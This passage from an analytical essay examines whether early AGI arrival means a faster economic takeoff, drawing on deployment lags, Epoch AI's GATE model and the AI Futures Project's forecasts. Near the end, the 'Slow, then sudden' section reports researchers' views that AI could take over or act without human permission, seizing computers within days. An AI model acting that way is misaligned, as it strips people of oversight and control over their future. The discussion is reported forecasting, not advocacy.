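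The link also depends on how arrival is defined. If someone dates the arrival of advanced AI from the year it has transformed the economy, rather than the year AGI exists, a long lag between the two makes arrival later and takeoff slower. Late arrival would then go with slow takeoff again, for reasons unrelated to compute.

### When early arrival changes the lags

The lag difference probably depends on the arrival date. If AGI arrives early, the world will have fewer robots and less experience of AI. If robot output doubles every three years, roughly the recent pace for drones, an AGI that arrives ten years later will start with ten times the output. At the pace of a wartime surge, which Denain and Rivière put at 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold growth a year, manufacturers would make up that difference in 1.4 to 1.8 years.

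Suppose this shortfall makes the early AGI's final lag 1.4 to 1.8 years longer but leaves the lag for weaker AI unchanged, because weaker AI mostly does office work. The added delay is more than the 1.2 years by which the early capability takeoff is shorter. In the example with a growing lag, the early impact takeoff then lasts 11.1 to 11.5 years, compared with 10.9 for the late one, so early arrival goes with a slightly slower takeoff. If the shortfall delayed the weaker AI equally, it would not change the length of the impact takeoff, because only the difference between the lags affects that length.

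A shortage of chips works differently, because Davidson's capability takeoff already includes it. His best guesses imply that by the time developers could train AGI, the world could run about 10 trillion copies. If training took 100,000 times less effective compute but each copy still needed the same computing power to run, the chips available then could run only about 100 million copies, other things equal. That would be plenty for AI research but too few to do all the world's mental work.

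Delays can also overlap with the capability takeoff instead of following it. Suppose hospitals, courts and ministries need 12 years to reorganize after AI actually does 20% of tasks, however quickly AI improves in the meantime. The impact takeoff then lasts 12 years whether AGI is early or late. With a starting lag of 2 years, the final lag is 12.3 years in the early case and 11.1 in the late one, and this gap exactly cancels the difference between the capability takeoffs. Real institutions probably fall between this case and the independent one, since better AI speeds up only some of their work.

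The need for money has the opposite effect. A capability takeoff of 2.9 years is more likely to exhaust investors' funds than one of 1.7 years, so slow adoption could lengthen the slower capability takeoff further and strengthen the original link between arrival date and takeoff speed.

None of these effects has a reliable estimate, and a later world might not be better prepared. Ten more years could bring simpler permits and more robots, but could also give professions more time to secure laws against AI. The compute-based argument gives the early takeoff an advantage of about a year, which any of these effects could outweigh.

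### GATE, a model that deploys AI as soon as it pays

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, which includes some of these delays. The model uses Davidson's effective FLOP gap to calculate what share of tasks AI can do at a given level of compute. An imaginary planner then divides the world's output between consumption, chips, AI research and other equipment to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner assigns a task to AI once the benefits exceed the costs.

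The model's planner cannot build equipment instantly because the cost rises steeply with the speed of construction. As in other weak-link models, the tasks done least well limit how much the others can add to output. The model considers two extreme cases for people whose work AI takes over. In one, they move immediately to tasks AI cannot do, and in the other, they never work again.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks. The model predicted 23% growth for 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

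They then tried to slow the model down by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that AI could ever do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers cannot change jobs. With all three assumptions, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

This result is good evidence that weak links and cautious investors do not by themselves rule out fast growth, but much weaker evidence about delay. The ban on changing jobs lowers output at each level of automation, but it doesn't make a hospital wait five years before using an AI that already works. GATE sets the organizational part of both lags in the lag formula to zero. It also treats physical and mental tasks alike and leaves out regulation and the supply of data. Not all of its omissions favor fast growth, since it also leaves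 out general scientific progress and rapid acceleration through software alone.

The planner's budget shows how much the missing delays might matter. Potlogea and Ho report that the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Accounting for investors' doubts and for research value they don't capture lowers this only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho are unsure why actual spending is so much lower, but their possible explanations include expected regulation and the cost of automating physical work.

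A deployment lag would explain part of the gap between the planner's $25 trillion and the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project planned to spend on data centers. At a discount rate of 10% a year, income that arrives ten years late is worth 39% of what it would be worth on time, which would make a large investment much less attractive. But the planner's figure is 50 times Stargate's, and delay alone cannot account for a difference that large. Either the model must be wrong in other ways, or investors must be wrong.

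Epoch AI says the model's outputs are not its own forecasts, and recommends using them for general patterns rather than exact numbers. The useful pattern for the link between early arrival and fast takeoff is that growth can speed up long before full automation if firms deploy AI whenever it is profitable, as the model assumes.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts what AI will be able to do and makes no attempt to date its effects on the economy. One of its milestones is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for it:

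| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All the dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast doesn't account for a government ban or a company's decision to hold back. The August model does now include one physical delay, the time needed to train a new model before developers can benefit from better algorithms. This delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

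The forecasters adjusted for other delays by hand. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his dates later because data might run short, but made his takeoff faster because AI could speed up chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead allowed for unknown steps that must happen in sequence by giving a quarter of his simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months. To allow for faster hardware progress, he also capped takeoff at ten, five or two years in three quarters of the simulations. The hardware adjustments depend on chipmakers using AI, so if chip plants took years to adopt it, these takeoffs would be too fast even as forecasts of capability.

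One of the group's methods also relies on adoption. It estimates how the leading AI company's revenue rises with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about tenfold for every 15 points, and combines this with a guess at what the revenue would be when an automated coder arrives. If customers became slower to buy, revenue would rise less with each point, and the predicted arrival date would be too late even if AI research were going as well as before. The forecasters give more weight to how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers, which avoids this problem.

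In November, the forecast timelines became much shorter. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's model.

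All the authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations of different trends place the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

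METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters have moved in the right direction but a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also distinguishes when AI gains an ability from when it affects the physical world.

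If the November forecast is right, AGI will arrive with almost none of the preparation that ten more years would bring. Denain and Rivière expect annual production of only about 200,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2027. The forecast itself could also lengthen the delays. Lifland and colleagues call for pausing AI development or slowing it greatly because they expect the superhuman researcher so soon. Faster progress may increase demand for such restraint, and a government that adopted it could delay AI's release and use as well as its development.

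### Slow everywhere

Delays could make both takeoffs slow. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario in which computing power limits AI research while factories and regulation limit automation. Over decades, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the results to get smarter still.

The post then gives the *AI 2027* scenario's objection that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. About half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If a research explosion made algorithms improve ten times as fast while the stock of chips stayed the same, overall progress would be five times as fast. That holds only if researchers can test their ideas without many more chips, and nobody has settled whether they can. But METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding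 up research at one company, which makes slow progress everywhere less plausible than it was a year ago.

Economists who doubt that AI will cause rapid growth don't necessarily support this scenario, because they may still expect AI to improve quickly. As the survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues showed, the main dispute is over AI's economic effects. Potlogea and Ho describe confident skeptics of rapid growth as dominant in the profession, and cite Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years.

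If everything were slow, the compute-based pattern would still partly hold, because the same shortages would delay AGI and lengthen the takeoff.

### Fast in AI research, slow outside

The pattern does not hold if AI research speeds up and the rest of the economy does not. Davidson leans toward expecting this for AI that its developers control. Chan and colleagues think AI may cause explosive progress in AI itself, but accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because of experiments, regulation and the time needed to build supply chains for specialized materials. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that desk-based research will flourish in the years up to 2030, but that any drugs approved by then will have to be ones already in development today.

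Growth theory gives another reason to expect a split. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not. Once the economy has settled into a steady pace, their model gives

growth = yearly improvement in technology ÷ share of income that goes to things nobody can accumulate

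The scarce inputs today are mainly workers, who together with land receive about two thirds of income. Technology that improves by 1% a year therefore produces growth of about 1.5% a year. If AI research tripled the rate of improvement to 3% but people still did the work, growth would be 4.5%. If machines replaced workers and only land remained scarce, with 5% of income, a 1% improvement would produce 20% growth. The largest gains therefore cannot come until firms have built and installed the machines.

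AI could be dangerous even if it changes the economy slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. AI could speed up both attack and defense in computer security, but in biology the delays that slow AI's benefits would slow defense more than attack.

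### Slow, then sudden

AI's impact could also come suddenly after years of little apparent change if superhuman AI removes the obstacles to its own use, as Davidson suggests. He expects competition to shorten delays in strategically important fields even before AI becomes superhuman. An army that hesitated over weak AI for ten years might adopt a much stronger system within months if a rival had one.

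Some researchers expect AI to force the change. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that people could lose control of the future during 2027. If that happened, years of experience with slow adoption would be a poor guide, because AI could act without human permission.

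A superhuman AI could take over computers in days, but available estimates suggest that building enough robots to double physical output would take about four to seven years. A sudden impact is therefore most plausible for office work, hacking and military power. In these areas, if the final lag is close to zero, the impact takeoff could be even shorter than the capability takeoff, and early arrival could leave almost no time to react.

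Different parts of the economy could follow different scenarios. AI companies already adopt their own models almost immediately, offices might wait for an AI that works like a remote employee, and hospitals might take another decade. World output would average these changes, so it wouldn't show how sudden some of them were.

Researchers could find out whether the lags are growing or shrinking by recording when AI first does each task reliably and when firms start using it for most of that task. If firms adopt AI faster for the tasks it mastered in 2026 than for those it mastered in 2023, the lag is shrinking, and AI's effects are likely to come more suddenly than its abilities did. The records would have to include tasks that firms have not yet handed over to AI. Otherwise, the newest tasks in the sample would all be ones that firms handed over quickly, and the lag would seem to shrink even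 if it was growing.
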